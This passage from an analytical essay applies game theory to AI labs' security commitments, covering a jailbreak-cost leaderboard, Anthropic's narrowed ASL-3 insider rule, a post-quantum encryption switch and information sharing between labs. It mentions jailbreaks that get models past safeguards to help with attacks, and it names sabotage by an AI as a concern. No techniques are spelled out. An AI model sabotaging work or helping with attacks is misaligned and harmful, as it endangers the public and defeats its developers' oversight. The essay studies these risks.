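*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research organisation FAR.AI (2026), reports a similar gap in released models. It shows how much an attacker would have to spend to get each of four models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to help for under $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use.

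These safeguards stop misuse by customers but not theft. They are still fairly hard to explain under the assurance reading, because Google and xAI could have tested their rivals' models and seen that stronger protection was possible. Anthropic and OpenAI may be in a different game from the other two, perhaps because they have more business customers who care about safeguards.

If Google and xAI catch up now that the results are public, that would fit both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma in which bad publicity is the penalty. To tell the two apart, someone would have to show the labs each other's results privately and see whether the weaker ones improved.

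### Anthropic's change to its rules on insiders

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it began to apply. Until then, the only employees outside its scope were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, excluded all "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. Anthropic announced that it had activated ASL-3 on 22 May (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

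Anthropic made the change because it thought the dangers ASL-3 addresses hardly depend on such employees. To help many amateurs make weapons, a model has to reach large numbers of people without its safeguards, and Anthropic thought a *jailbreak*, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also thought few employees could steal the weights. For models that automate the work of junior researchers, its main concern was sabotage by the AI itself. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" in its list of versions.

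Critics doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic had not published how many employees had the relevant access, and those employees could make up a large share of its technical staff. Criminal hackers, whom the standard still covers, often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a lab that can't stop an employee may not be able to stop the hackers either. Other people might steal the model for commercial reasons and then spread it.

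The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic could not meet the old standard. If so, the policy would have required temporary measures that gave the same protection, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those were impossible, Anthropic would have had to delete the weights. Anthropic may have had suitable measures in place, but nobody outside the company can tell.

The change fits the prisoner's dilemma prediction that labs loosen standards when those standards begin to constrain them. It does not fit the prediction that labs fall short in secret, because Anthropic published the new text with an explanation. A lab that wanted to cheat secretly could have kept the old text and violated it. But employees would have known about the violation and could have reported it, and changing the text removed that risk.

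The assurance reading explains the episode less well. On that reading, a lab lowers its standard when it loses confidence in its rivals, but Anthropic did not mention rivals in its explanation. Taken at face value, the explanation describes deadlock. If protection against trusted insiders hardly lowers the risk from these models, a and s are both small, and no lab would want to pay for that protection even if every other lab did.

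Anthropic takes a different view of insiders for more capable models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate research, every leading developer should be able to stop even malicious insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive. Anthropic does not commit to doing this unilaterally, but it plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour. This difference between what it recommends for all leading developers and what it plans to do itself fits the assurance reading, as do the rest of its plans and recommendations.

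Anthropic loosened other promises too. In October 2024, it stopped requiring protection against *distillation*, in which a rival trains a model on another model's outputs, under its lower security standard, reasoning that models under that standard were not yet dangerous. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had also dropped a promise to define the next tier, ASL-4, before it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy containing the promise was "outdated". Anthropic had an argument for each change, but a rival deciding how far to trust it would notice that they all reduced what it had to do.

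### Activating ASL-3 early

The activation itself is better evidence for harmony. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing for the standard although its latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require it. Anthropic then applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 before determining whether that model needed it. The new protections included limits on outgoing traffic.

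Anthropic's policy treats a model as dangerous until the company can show that it isn't, so once Anthropic could not rule out the danger, applying ASL-3 was part of keeping the pledge rather than spending above it. The earlier preparation went further than the policy required, but it was also the cheapest way to avoid delaying Opus 4. That preparation therefore fits both harmony and a lab that treated its own rule as a constraint. It counts against the view that the policy had no effect on what Anthropic did.

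### An earlier switch to new encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were withholding their methods. Both companies brought forward their own switch to *post-quantum cryptography*, which relies on different mathematics, from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to switch sooner. They also said they had tightened security around their most capable models. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, called the announcement a rare joint statement.

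Two rivals had accepted the same deadline for an expensive security upgrade, with no fine for missing it. The assurance reading predicts roughly this behavior. Announcing the deadline together also let each company know what the other intended.

But the news that prompted the switch was about attackers, and it gave neither lab evidence of whether the other was careful. If thieves might soon be able to break a lab's encryption, the lab has more to gain from replacing it whatever its rivals do. In the model, a rises, and a large enough rise turns either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma into harmony or chicken, in which a lab will keep the pledge even if its rival doesn't. New encryption also slows researchers much less than an air-gapped network does, so c is probably small compared with its value for SL5. The US government had also called for a faster switch three days earlier, so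 the companies were under outside pressure.

The agreement is also narrower than it could have been. Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle had joined Anthropic and OpenAI on 2 December in supporting the government's call. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) contains no shared deadline. If Google and the others adopt the first half of 2027 as their deadline without being told to, that will be some evidence of matching.

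The deadline is still only a promise, which a lab in a prisoner's dilemma could also have made. Part of it will be easier to check than most security pledges, because outsiders can test which encryption a company's public servers offer, though not the connections inside its data centres. If the public servers switch on time and the internal systems are late, the prisoner's dilemma reading will fit better. If an auditor finds that both switched on time, harmony or the assurance reading will fit better. Outsiders can't test the promise to tighten security around the best models in this way, because the companies did not say what they changed.

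### What labs tell one another

Labs cooperate more readily on information than on protection. In Wang and colleagues' study, nine of the sixteen companies showed that they shared information with others. All sixteen belonged to a body set up for sharing, but only seven got credit for sharing information about risks through such a body. Two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had an agreement to share non-public information with the government.

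OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that they looked for invented facts and misaligned behaviour, and that each hoped to learn about problems its own tests had missed. Inviting a rival to look for faults fits the assurance reading better than the prisoner's dilemma. However, the tests covered publicly available models, which a competitor could have examined anyway, and neither company inspected the other's defences against theft.

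In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed a letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) quotes their call for "collective action". The letter was mostly about protecting hospitals, water plants and other infrastructure. Signing it required almost nothing of the labs, and some of them sell tools for cyber defence, so it fits all the readings.

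Sharing warnings about attackers is generally a poor test of which reading fits. A lab that tells its rivals which accounts are distilling its models gives up little and may get equally useful warnings in return. Distillation hurts each lab's own business, so a lab could want to share these warnings even if it skimped on measures that mainly protect other people. Labs would reveal more about their intentions by sharing penetration test results with one another, because those results could embarrass them.

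Outside reviews are also mixed evidence. METR's reviews of Anthropic and the auditors promised under the White House accord count against the strongest form of the prisoner's dilemma reading, in which labs resist all inspection. But both mainly concern how models behave. Nobody has published a comparable review of how well a leading lab protects its model weights, the area where a bad result would be most embarrassing and a detailed report would be most useful to thieves.

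### Different labs and different levels

The record makes more sense if the game can differ between labs and between levels of security. For the leading labs, protection against ordinary criminals may be close to a harmony game, since they have a lot to lose and seem to have bought much of that protection. At SL4 and above, they have prepared little and keep asking for everyone to move together. Their statements fit an assurance game, but their conduct so far fits any of an assurance game without trust, a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock.

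The labs probably also have different payoffs. Anthropic has published more about its security and accepted more outside review than most of its rivals, though it has also loosened its standards. xAI stopped answering the institute's survey and released a model with weak safeguards. If xAI gains more from a head start than from mutual security, Anthropic could be right not to rely on a general agreement even if its own payoffs are those of an assurance game.

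Almost any conduct fits this explanation if each lab can be in a different game at each security level, so the explanation needs a testable prediction. One such prediction is that leading labs will keep improving basic security without much pressure, but that none will reach SL4 until it has credible evidence about its rivals or faces a penalty for falling short. If an inspector certified one leading lab at SL4 and the others followed with no threat of a penalty, that would strongly support the assurance reading. If they stayed at SL3, their conduct would look much more like a prisoner's dilemma.
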